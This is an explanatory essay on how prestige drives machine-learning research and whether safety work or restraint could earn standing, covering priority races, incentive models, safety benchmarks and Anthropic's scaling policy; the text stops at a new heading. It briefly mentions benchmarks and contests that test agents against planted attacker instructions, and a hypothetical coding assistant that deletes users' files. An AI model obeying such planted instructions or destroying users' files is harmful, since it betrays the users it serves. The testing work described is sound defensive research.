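# Prestige incentives in machine-learning research and whether safety can become a status marker

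## How researchers earn standing, and what safety means here

Machine-learning researchers build computer systems that learn skills from data. They work for pay, out of curiosity, and for standing, which is the regard in which peers hold a researcher or an organisation. Much of that regard goes to people who raise capability, meaning what an AI system can do as measured by its performance on tasks. Some people who worry that such systems might do harm have proposed using the desire for standing to promote safety. If peers admired work that makes systems safer, or admired a colleague who held back something dangerous, the wish for admiration might restrain developers whom laws and contracts barely reach. Whether it could depends first on how scientists gain recognition, which sociologists began studying long before AI was an industry.

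### Recognition as the currency of science

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described recognition by qualified peers as the coin with which science rewards its members. A handful of people give their names to an era, a few more win a Nobel Prize, others collect medals and named chairs, and nearly everyone else relies on citations. Merton called the citation a "pellet" of recognition. A citation directs readers to a source and credits its author, and over the years these credits build a reputation.

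Merton argues that salary, promotion, equipment and staff all derive from peer recognition. Ryan Hill, who studies scientific incentives at the Kellogg School of Management, says in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) that he needs people to see his discoveries as novel if he wants credit "that I can turn into salary". However, an employer can pay a researcher whatever it likes, but only people who understand the work can grant standing, and fame with the general public is a poor substitute. Merton closes with the economist Paul Samuelson's remark that scholars work for each other's applause.

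Scientists in this system come to own a result only by giving it away, because nobody can credit them for it until it is public. Merton traces this arrangement to Henry Oldenburg, the seventeenth-century editor of the Royal Society's *Transactions*, who persuaded habitually secretive researchers to disclose their work by offering recorded credit in return. Science has long rewarded disclosure this way, but it has no obvious way to reward researchers for keeping a result secret.

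Standing also depends on who publishes first. The priority rule is the scientific custom of giving that researcher most or all of the credit. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends it as an efficient way to spread effort across research programmes, since a second discovery of the same thing usually brings society little extra benefit. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes the first finding will hold up, and that the rule discourages researchers from repeating the work to check it.

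The penalty for coming second is hard to measure because a beaten team often drops its project. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) addressed this problem by using the Protein Data Bank, an archive in which structural biologists must deposit the protein structures they solve before journals will publish them. Deposits stay hidden for some months, so Hill and Stein could find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either result was public. The paper that came out second drew 21 percent fewer citations and was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It still received 44 percent of the pair's citations, which is far from winner-take-all. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a much larger citation penalty of 59 percent.

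The fear of losing a race may itself do damage. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2024) reasoned that the most promising projects attract the most rivals and therefore get the most hurried work. Their data support this. Teams working on the most contested proteins deposited their structures two months sooner, and the quality was significantly lower, according to Kellogg Insight. Machine learning has no comparable archive, and few of its problems have a single right answer, so these figures are only a rough guide to the harm a lost race does there.

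Credit also tends to go to people who already have it. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which whoever has shall be given more. He called the longer process cumulative advantage, in which early success brings better posts, equipment and colleagues, which in turn bring further success. In one of his examples, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane thought his student S. K. Roy deserved about 95 percent of the credit for a set of experiments on rice, but doubted that Roy would get it. Roy had no doctorate, so Haldane expected colleagues to conclude either that the research was no good or that Haldane had done it.

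In an experiment reported in *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) showed referees the same manuscript with a prominent author's name, a little-known author's name, or no name. Rejection was recommended by 23 percent of referees who saw the prominent name, 48 percent who saw no name, and 65 percent who saw the little-known name. Citations in the protein races also favored well-known labs. When a well-known lab beat an obscure one, it took 65 percent of the pair's citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one took only 46 percent.

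### From a first paper to a job offer

A doctoral student who has found a way to make language models better at mathematics needs a benchmark to persuade anyone. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. If her score beats the best published result, she can claim the state of the art, and she will put that claim in her abstract. Some benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking by score or by users' votes, which developers have learned to game. Scores are attractive because a stranger can take them in within seconds, without reading the paper.

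She posts the paper online before any referee has seen it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, even senior people in machine learning have largely given up journals for preprint servers, partly to reduce the risk that someone else publishes first. Then she submits it to a large annual conference, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026, or about four reviews a paper. Most of the referees are busy researchers working unpaid.

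Before 2018, ICLR's referees could see who had written each paper. *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021) treats the switch to anonymous review as a natural experiment and ranks authors by how often others had cited them. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022), summarising research on 5,027 ICLR submissions, reports that scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the switch. In principle this helps students, but a referee who follows the field may already have seen a student's preprint, with her name and her supervisor's on it.

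Liu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how peer review might affect the research itself. Let *y* be the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of merit instead of careful checking. An author's gain from writing to please referees, compared with doing riskier exploratory work, is α + β*y*, where α is the gain when every referee checks carefully and β is how fast the gain grows as careful checking gets rarer. A referee's gain from taking shortcuts is γ + κ*x*, where *x* is the share of authors who write for acceptance. Shortcuts benefit referees more as *x* rises and the number of papers rises with it. Suppose that β and κ are positive, that α and γ are negative, and that α + β and γ + κ are positive. Then the community can settle into either of two stable states, one with exploratory work and careful reviews and one with neither, and nobody gains by changing habits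 alone. The model is not a measurement of a real conference, but it does give a reason why a field's tastes might persist without anyone having chosen them, and why a large enough temporary push might change them permanently.

If the referees accept the student's paper, she then has to get people to notice it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, found this the most surprising part of his own job search. In his newsletter Interconnects, he judged that getting work noticed is harder than doing good work (*The AI research job market shit show (and my experience)*, 2023). Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference opens. So the student writes a thread about hers. She also releases her code and an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters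 anyone can download, run and modify, because people who build on her work will cite it. *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market* recounts that the whole field once shared its work, but the largest companies have since retreated from this custom.

Industry pay is tempting for doctoral students in computer science, whose average stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. But the jobs are hard to get. Lambert's *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* (Interconnects, 2026) describes employers who cannot attract the candidates they want and junior applicants for whom hiring is "a bit of a wall". A summary of his advice on BestHub adds that contributing to open-source projects helps junior applicants, while a long list of papers on which they are neither first nor last author counts against them. When Lambert looked for a job in 2023,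 his interviews were mostly conversations about research, with some coding. This is one person's view of the market, though he has both applied for jobs and hired.

A researcher who takes a job at a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind may lose some of her means of earning more standing. Transformer reports that such companies began restricting what their staff could publish in about 2022. Her pay goes up, and her employer's name gives her some of the standing she used to get from citations.

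### What she could have done for safety

The student in that story could have worked on safety instead of mathematics. A safety contribution is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The term covers evaluations (tests of what a system can or will do), safeguards against misuse, alignment research (getting systems to act in accordance with human values) and interpretability research (working out what goes on inside a trained model). If she had built a test of how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, she would still have had a paper, a dataset and a table of scores for her peers to read, use and cite. They might not have thought as well of her for it, but opinion of safety work has changed. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher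 at Harvard, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic".

Restraint, by contrast, means choosing not to build, publish or release something, or delaying it, because of the harm it might do. Suppose the student trains a model, finds it alarmingly good at breaking into computers, and deletes it. She has no paper or anything else that others could cite. If she tells people, they have only her word that the model worked, and from outside her decision looks the same as a failed project. Companies have a similar problem, because they also withhold things for commercial reasons. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that when he wanted to publish, most of the comments he got from reviewers outside the research team were about how the work would look.

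The priority rule makes matters worse for her, though how much worse depends on how long she waits. The 44 percent share in Hill and Stein's races went to teams that had already finished and published soon after the winner. Teams that lost the race before submitting to a top journal were rarely, if ever, accepted there. A delay of weeks might therefore lose her less credit than researchers imagine, but she gets none for a model she never publishes. She can recover some credit, for a safety contribution, by publishing the test that revealed the danger while keeping the model to herself.

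People who want to change this usually propose making safety a status marker, a trait that peers read as evidence of competence. A state-of-the-art score is one, and the referees in Huber and colleagues' study suggest that a famous name is too. Moral approval is not enough, because colleagues may admire the student for deleting her model and still hire the person who published a better one. For safety to work as a marker, a recruiter who saw that she had tested her model carefully would have to conclude that she was the better engineer. That inference is safest when the trait is a costly signal, an act that someone without the underlying quality would find too hard to fake.

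### Developers whom the law reaches weakly

Much of the interest in peer regard comes from how hard it is to govern small developers. Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the best current capability, are easy to find because training such a model in 2025 takes more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer. Diffuse developers are the many academics, start-ups, open-weight teams and hobbyists who build models outside those companies, often by adapting weights that others have released. Regulators cannot license developers they cannot identify. A company can bind its customers by contract and cut off those who use its model over the internet, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

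That is why the release of weights causes such alarm. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026 and made strong claims about its cybersecurity skills, critics of open models argued that an open-weight equivalent would let many parties carry out attacks before the world's digital infrastructure was ready. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, called this fearmongering and argued that the policies it inspired could weaken cybersecurity.

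Concern for reputation can spread a norm across borders where no single law applies. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* points out that patent law is written down and differs from country to country, whereas the rules of scientific priority are unwritten and apply everywhere. Researchers in dozens of jurisdictions already follow these rules without state enforcement because their reputations depend on it. A custom of caution might spread in the same way, but it would bind only people who want the respect of those who hold to it, such as the student hoping for a job. A hobbyist who releases models under a pseudonym may care only what other hobbyists think, and someone who means to do harm will not care about earning anyone's respect.

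Opinion on the proposal falls into roughly three camps. One holds that standing follows capability and will continue to, because peers reward what they can measure and use. Another holds that conferences, employers and funders can make safety a source of standing. The third would honour openness and distrusts restraint; Lambert, for instance, told Turing Post that open models will drive the next ten years of AI research. The camps disagree about whether referees and recruiters already reward safety work, and whether anyone who doesn't already favour restraint admires a developer for withholding a model. They also disagree about whether prestige would improve safety research or fill it with safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains or routine product work as progress on safety, and about how far the experience of other professions that learned caution applies to machine learning.

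## The view that standing follows capability

A person can care a great deal about safety and still expect it to keep earning less standing than capability, because capability gains are easier for other people to see. A researcher who beats the state of the art has a score that strangers can check, sometimes within hours. A company with a stronger model can let customers try it on their own work the same day. But a researcher who makes that model less likely to help a criminal has reduced the chance of something that might never have happened anyway, and she will struggle to show by how much.

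Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that peers judge empirical work in machine learning mainly by how it changes a single number on a well-known test set. Results that explain why a system behaves as it does go underreported, which is a disadvantage for interpretability research because it consists largely of such explanations. Diaz-Rodriguez is arguing for reform and did not count papers, so this is an insider's criticism rather than a measurement.

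On this view, financial incentives also favor capability. Customers pay for tasks that a model can finish, and investors want more customers. The people a safeguard protects are often neither customers nor investors. A hospital that avoids a cyberattack because of a safeguard does not know which AI company prevented it, and may never have bought anything from that company.

### Why avoided harm earns so little credit

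Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2 percent chance each year of contributing to a serious accident, and that a new safeguard halves it. The chance of a year without such an accident rises from 98 to 99 percent, so a colleague who observes one accident-free year learns almost nothing about whether the safeguard works. People may blame the engineer who built the safeguard if an accident happens, but they will rarely have an occasion to thank her for preventing one.

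Factories have the same trouble with maintenance. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. A supervisor who is behind schedule can skip planned maintenance, and output rises at once because the machines keep running. When the machines start to fail some time later, the line falls further behind, leaving even less time for maintenance. In most of the organisations studied, this spiral stopped improvement programmes from getting under way.

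Like a factory that neglects its machines, an AI company that cuts short its safety tests gains time immediately. The factory eventually slows down as its machines wear out, but the company may never be harmed by a careless release, which may instead hurt strangers years later through a copy of the model that someone else has modified.

The priority rule also penalizes waiting. Scientists who lost the protein races that Hill and Stein studied received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices 34 percent fewer, in addition to what they lost on the beaten paper. Researchers also overestimate the risk. The structural biologists in the survey put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, compared with about 3 percent estimated from the archive's records.

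People who fear losing a race check their work less. In a survey experiment across several sciences, Hill and Stein varied how competitive a project seemed, and researchers who thought it very competitive chose to work faster and run fewer quality checks. In Hill and Stein's protein data, quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower for the most promising structures than for the least promising. The drop was smaller among publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that the reward for publishing first caused the haste more than the difficulty of the proteins did. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Nobody can fix an open-weight model released without safety tests in the same way, because people already have copies.

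### A model of divided effort

Even a researcher who values safety has limited time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when a worker has several duties and an employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out conditions under which the opponents are right and a flat salary works better than a bonus.

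A simple version of their model fits the researcher's choice. She picks an amount of capability effort, *c*, and an amount of safety effort, *s*, to maximise

α*c* + β*s* − (*c*²/2 + *s*²/2 + *kcs*).

Here α is the standing she earns for each unit of capability effort, and β is the standing she earns for each unit of safety effort. (Both letters meant something else in Liu and colleagues' model of peer review.) The bracket is what the work costs her in time and fatigue. The squared terms make each further hour harder than the last. The number *k* sets how much an hour on one kind of work raises the cost of an hour on the other; it lies between 0 and 1 when the two compete. At her best choice, a little more of either kind of effort costs exactly what it earns, so α = *c* + *ks* and β = *s* + *kc*. Solving these gives

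*c* = (α − *k*β)/(1 − *k*²) and *s* = (β − *k*α)/(1 − *k*²).

The table sets *k* at 0.5. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Reward for capability (α) | Reward for safety (β) | Capability effort (*c*) | Safety effort (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

When α rises from 1 to 1.3, safety effort falls from 0.13 to zero, although the reward for safety has not changed. (The formula gives a slightly negative number, but effort cannot be negative.) She does safety work only while β is greater than *k*α, which here means α below 1.2. A field could therefore lose its safety work without anyone thinking less of safety, because capability work had become more prestigious. Small changes in the reward for safety can also have a large effect. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.8 at the original α triples safety effort.

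Cutting α to 0.8 doubles safety effort without any new reward for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less. If nobody can measure safety work, the employer can encourage it only by rewarding capability work less. Suppose an employer values a unit of each kind of effort at 1, can measure capability work exactly, and has a researcher who would do a fair amount of safety work without being rewarded for it. With *k* at 0.5, the best α is 1 − *k*, so the employer should reward capability work at half its value.

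No one controls how much standing a researcher has. An employer can pay a fixed salary regardless of results, but it cannot stop people elsewhere from citing and admiring whoever tops a leaderboard. This makes the problem harder than the one Holmstrom and Milgrom addressed, because the employer in their model could choose the rewards.

They also considered splitting the work. If one employee takes the tasks that are hard to measure and another takes those that are easy to measure, the employer can strongly reward the measurable work without drawing anyone away from the rest. A lab with a separate safety team has done something like this. But in their model the employee with the hard-to-measure tasks has weaker incentives, and they warn that some tasks cannot always be separated, such as producing a lot and producing it well. A researcher deciding how long to test her own model before posting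 it is doing both.

### Habits that spread without anyone choosing them

The researcher in that model weighs up her rewards, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, reached a gloomy result with scientists who never cheat and need not respond to incentives at all. They simulated 100 labs, each of which puts a level of effort between 1 and 100 into rigorous methods. More effort means fewer false findings but also fewer studies. Only one in ten of the new hypotheses that the labs test is true. A lab can always publish a new positive result but never a new negative one.

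After each round, one lab closes and a new one opens. The program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest, then draws ten again and lets the one with the most accumulated credit found a successor. The new lab copies its parent's methods, with an occasional small random change. This represents successful supervisors whose students go on to run their own labs.

Smaldino and McElreath's formulas show why careless labs outcompete careful ones. A lab at the starting effort of 75 begins a study in about 63 percent of rounds, and 5 percent of its tests of false hypotheses come out positive. A lab at the minimum effort begins a study every round, and two-thirds of its tests of false hypotheses come out positive. The careless lab publishes nearly nine times as many new findings, and almost nine in ten of them are wrong. Over a million simulated rounds, average effort collapsed and false findings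 multiplied.

Smaldino and McElreath then let labs check each other's results. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned by publishing it. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly when half of all studies were replications. They found the reason in a simpler version of the simulation. Heavy checking could push the average careless lab's score below the average careful lab's, but a few careless labs escaped by luck and scored highest of all. The average has little effect on which kind of lab spreads when only the very top labs produce successors.

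Smaldino and McElreath also had some evidence from real science. They gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists, in the social and behavioural sciences. Average power to detect small effects was 24 percent, and it had not improved between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated pleas from methodologists. They call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive. None of this requires scientists to act in bad faith. In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Smaldino writes that he chooses to believe most scientists really want to learn about the world.

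The same thing could happen in AI. If two equally well-meaning students differ only in how long they test a model before releasing it, the quicker one could publish more, get the faculty job, and train students who also test too briefly. But safety research is itself publishable, and a student who specialises in evaluations may turn out papers as fast as one who specialises in mathematics. Nothing in the simulation suggests that her choice of topic would hurt her career. The argument that competition for jobs disfavours safety is much stronger for checks that never appear in a paper, and for any decision to wait.

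The simulation also has limits. Smaldino and McElreath expect their result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if cutting effort raises output, but they did not present a full sensitivity analysis. They also kept the value of each kind of publication constant throughout each run. They hope institutions will change what gets people hired.

### When safety work pays

In the model of divided effort, safety loses out because the two kinds of work compete and β stays fixed while α rises, but neither condition has to hold.

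If a coding assistant sometimes deletes its user's files, customers can't leave it unsupervised with real work, however capable it is. Fixing the fault therefore makes its capability worth more to them. A term *mcs* in the researcher's reward captures this effect, where *m* measures how much each kind of effort raises the value of the other. She then behaves as though *k* had fallen to *k* − *m*. If *k* and *m* are both 0.5, they cancel, and with β at 0.6 she puts 0.6 into safety whatever the value of α. If *m* is 0.7 and *k* and β stay the same, raising α from 1 to 1.3 increases her safety effort from 0.83 to 0.90.

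The two kinds of work can also make each other easier. A researcher who finds out why a model gives false answers may find it easier to raise its score. Repenning and Sterman saw something similar in factories, where an hour spent on improvement takes an hour away from production today but can make every later hour more productive. In the companies that succeeded, managers often spent the time they saved on further improvement.

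This helps only if the credit reaches the person doing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best way to pay a worker depends on whether two tasks make each other easier for her, not on whether they make each other more profitable for her employer. A lab may earn a great deal from a reliable assistant while the engineer who made it reliable gets no more regard than before, so for her *m* is zero. Some safeguards also do not make a product more useful. Most customers gain nothing when a model refuses to help someone else build a weapon, and no customer can use a model that its developer withholds.

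The rewards can change. Hill and Stein note that some journals now offer a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after a rival has published first. This reduces the penalty for delay. Regard for safety might also reinforce itself as more of the people who confer it do safety work, as careful refereeing does in Liu and colleagues' model. But when α rises, β must rise too or safety effort will fall. In the illustrative model, when α goes from 1 to 1.3, β must rise from 0.6 to 0.75 to keep safety effort at 0.13.

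## The view that safety can be made to earn standing

Safety work earns less prestige partly because it is hard to measure. People who hold the second view think that researchers could measure far more of it than they do now, and would then compete on it as keenly as they do on mathematics or coding. In their view, the field could keep competing for high scores, because a score can also measure how hard a model is to misuse.

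Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety made this case in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts. They proposed working through the customs of machine learning, which they considered unusually good at solving technical problems. They also wanted safety researchers to avoid advancing capability along the way, and thought preventing catastrophes would take better incentives and a culture of safety as well as technical work.

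### Giving researchers a score to beat

Even if an argument that AI could be dangerous persuades a doctoral student, it may not give her anything to submit to a conference. It may well fail to persuade her. Hendrycks and Woodside suspect that capabilities researchers have a motive to dismiss the danger, because taking it seriously would mean feeling guilty or changing topic, possibly at great personal sacrifice.

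In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues sorted safety research into four problems: making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering systems, and reducing hazards in deployment. Hendrycks later explained that they wrote the paper for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster).

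People who dismiss talk of AI catastrophe as science fiction can still work on a safety benchmark. A student who holds this view may happily build an AI assistant that is harder to hijack if a good score will get her a paper, and a referee who shares her doubts can see that her score is better than last year's.

Hendrycks and Woodside had other reasons for trusting metrics. To turn a vague worry into a number, researchers have to decide what would count as progress, and others can then detect small gains and build on them. Hendrycks and Woodside also doubted that experts can pick good ideas in advance, because many deep learning methods work for reasons that nobody understands even in hindsight. Good datasets also often remain useful after new techniques make older ones obsolete.

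Few benchmarks catch on, however. In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, Hendrycks, who helped create the capability benchmarks MMLU and MATH, argues that a single weakness can keep a benchmark from being adopted. He points to ease of use, cost, connection to a real problem, tractability, resistance to gaming, and room for new methods. If, for example, a new benchmark had an independent 80 percent chance of being good enough on each of these six counts, it would have only about a 26 percent chance of being good enough on all of them. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, which makes popular benchmarks more popular.

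Much of his advice would make credit easier to win. He says a benchmark should give one overall number, because people won't remember a dozen. Current systems should do badly on it, since researchers who see a score of 90 percent assume that little is left to do. The paper introducing it should include a method that beats the obvious one, to show that progress is possible. The benchmark should also be large enough to detect an improvement of 1 percent, which he says usually takes at least a few thousand test examples. He is right, since even on 2,500 questions, chance alone typically shifts a score near 50 percent by about one percentage point.

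### What the prizes achieved

The Center for AI Safety tried the idea in SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks that opened in March 2024. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that it drew nearly one hundred submissions. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily people could evaluate the results. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each. Schmidt Sciences funded the prizes.

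Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, won a first prize. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used it to test frontier models. AgentDojo also won a first prize. It uses 97 tasks and more than 600 security tests to check whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, keep working properly when an attacker plants instructions in the data they read.

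The winners and their institutions advertised the prize. Stanford Law School announced in *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* that Cybench had earned national recognition. Invariant Labs, which developed AgentDojo with ETH Zurich, called the Center for AI Safety "prestigious". But press offices celebrate most prizes, so these announcements are weak evidence of what referees and recruiters think.

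The prize also explains little of the winners' success. AgentDojo had appeared at NeurIPS, and Cybench had found its users, before the judges announced their decision in April 2025. Some entrants might have built the same benchmarks without a competition. Cybench also breaks Hendrycks's rule about size, because each of its 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points. That did not deter the institutes or Anthropic, probably because they wanted to know how dangerous a model was, not to edge past a rival's score. A safety benchmark can evidently be useful to testers without attracting the competition among ordinary researchers that was originally planned.

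Other organisers have made competition the main draw. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a challenge with the British institute in which participants tried to make AI agents misbehave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the $171,800 prize pool. Thousands of people took part, and 161 won an average of just under $1,070 each. Even if only 2,000 people entered, the pool was less than $90 per entrant, so money alone seems unlikely to explain the turnout. Amazon held a tournament in which university teams either built AI coding assistants or attacked them. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won among the defending teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025).

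Contest results can also earn ordinary academic credit. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., NeurIPS 2025) reported on a large public competition of this sort and found almost no correlation between how well agents resisted attack and how capable or large their models were. If that holds generally, a developer cannot climb a ranking for resistance to attack just by training a bigger model, and peers who admired the winner would be admiring a skill separate from building capable models.

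*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as the most common way of trying to reduce AI risks, although researchers dispute how well they measure safety.

### The race to the top

Companies compete for standing too. Anthropic has long argued that a leading developer can improve the whole industry by adopting a safeguard that its rivals then feel pressure to copy. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would not deploy a model that showed certain dangerous abilities, or train a more powerful one, until specified safeguards were in place. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), said in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. He hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would build on each other's ideas.

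Anthropic (2026) later defined this race as one in which companies have incentives to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic explained in these statements what a rival would lose by refusing to join. The most likely losses are staff and customers. Engineers with several job offers may prefer an employer they consider responsible, and a hospital may not want to explain why it bought from the one company without a safety policy. Amodei did say that work on the policy sent his own employees "a meaningful signal", since he spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on it for three months and a co-founder spent half of theirs. That time made the signal fairly credible, because an executive who cared only about appearances could have left the drafting to someone else.

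Rivals copied the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic, and some companies also added filters against requests for help with biological weapons. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks.

The companies may not have adopted these policies mainly to earn regard. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many companies promised governments that they would write policies of this kind, and a company that expects regulation has an interest in shaping it. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to include such policies in their rules for frontier developers. Where those rules apply, the practice no longer depends on whether it earns regard.

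In February 2026, Anthropic dropped language that had called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) ranked the change among the most dramatic policy shifts the AI industry had yet seen. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but, according to Williams and Freund, will now adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

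Anthropic argued that if one company stopped alone, it would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. The old promise had never been absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Many people took the promise as binding anyway, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. They report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments as a result.

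Another of Anthropic's reasons is that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It had hoped that crossing one would be a clear event that could rally other companies and governments. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A company that paused on such evidence would struggle to convince its peers that it had been prudent rather than timid.

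The framework spread because a company gives up little by publishing one, and anyone can check that it exists. The pledge did not survive because a company that pauses could lose its place at the frontier, and outsiders may never agree that the pause was necessary. So far, the race to the top has worked best for practices that are easy to see and require little sacrifice.

Anthropic still wants other companies to imitate it. It has promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost, and Williams and Freund hope that others will make the same promise. They also worry that rivals will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

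### When regard is enough to change a decision

*The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms* (McAdams, 1997), a work of legal scholarship, helps explain why visibility matters so much. It traces norms, the informal rules that people feel obliged to follow, to the desire for other people's esteem. Under certain conditions, people lose nothing by thinking less of someone, so a group can punish rule-breakers without paying anybody to do it. A norm can arise when people want esteem, broadly agree on what deserves it, and have some chance of seeing who complies.

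For caution to earn standing, researchers must also know that their peers admire it. *Self-esteem and social esteem* points out that social esteem encourages actions that people *believe* others approve of. If most researchers privately admired caution but each thought the rest did not, their admiration would not restrain anyone.

One person's opinion is usually a weak incentive, but McAdams argues that it can produce a powerful norm when people compete to be heroic or struggle to avoid being deviant. If thorough safety testing became a norm in this way, the first developers to do it might win admiration, while later ones would do it to avoid embarrassment. In *Norms in Law and Economics*, McAdams and Eric Rasmusen reserve the word "norm" for a pattern of behaviour that approval or disapproval helps to sustain. By that definition, companies' safety frameworks are a norm only if people think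 less of a company that has none.

A small calculation shows how approval and visibility combine. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 to a developer, and that the full approval of her peers for holding it back would be worth 25. Let *x* be the share of peers who approve of restraint and *v* the chance that they notice hers. She can expect regard worth 25*xv* from holding back, so she does so if

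25*xv* > 10, which means *x* > 0.4/*v*.

| Chance that peers notice (*v*) | Share of peers who must approve (*x*) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | More than 40% |
| 0.8 | More than 50% |
| 0.5 | More than 80% |
| 0.4 | No share is enough |

In the last row, even unanimous approval is worth only 10, which is no more than the value of release. Suppose that 60 percent of her peers approve and *v* is 0.4, so restraint earns her 6. Winning over the rest would raise this to 10, and she would still be no better off holding back. Doubling the chance that peers notice would raise her payoff from 6 to 12, even with approval still at 60 percent.

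Visibility (*v*) and opinion (*x*) have the same effect in the formula. If only 30 percent of peers approve, restraint earns at most 7.5, however visible it is. Visibility matters more than opinion when it is scarcer, as it probably is for restraint, since peers can easily mistake a deleted model for a failed one. McAdams notes that legal protections of privacy can impede norms, and commercial secrecy may have the same effect here. A developer could raise *v* by letting an outside evaluator examine the model and confirm what it could do, but her peers would have to trust the evaluator.

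The calculation also assumes that peers who do not approve are indifferent. If they instead think less of her, and their disapproval counts as much as the others' approval, her expected regard becomes 25*v*(2*x* − 1). At *v* = 0.8 she now needs more than 75 percent of her peers to approve, up from 50. If fewer than half approve, making her restraint more visible gives her more reason to release.

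### What supporters still have to show

Researchers will clearly build safety benchmarks and enter safety contests, but supporters of this view need to show that such work also impresses people outside safety research, such as recruiters for general engineering jobs. A prize that only safety researchers admire will mostly reward people who would have done the work anyway. The evidence would be much better if a strong research group with no earlier interest in safety took up a safety benchmark after the prize money had gone.

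Strong evidence for this view would be a company keeping an expensive safeguard to protect its reputation when its rivals had no such safeguard and no law requiring one was coming. The spread of safety frameworks is weaker evidence, because the frameworks were cheap and governments were asking for them. What happened to the pause pledge counts against the view, but not decisively, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

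Restraint can earn a developer standing only if outsiders can confirm that she held something back and enough of the people whose opinion she values approve. The share who approve could be well above half among the peers of a student who hopes to join a frontier lab, and close to zero among a hobbyist's peers.

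## The view that openness, not restraint, deserves the honour

Some researchers would think less of a developer for withholding a model, even if she could prove how capable it was. In their view, science advances because people show each other their work, and a company that hides its own benefits from everyone else's without contributing. They think a developer should lose standing for secrecy, and many of them doubt that fear of harm is the real reason for it.

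### Why scientists share at all

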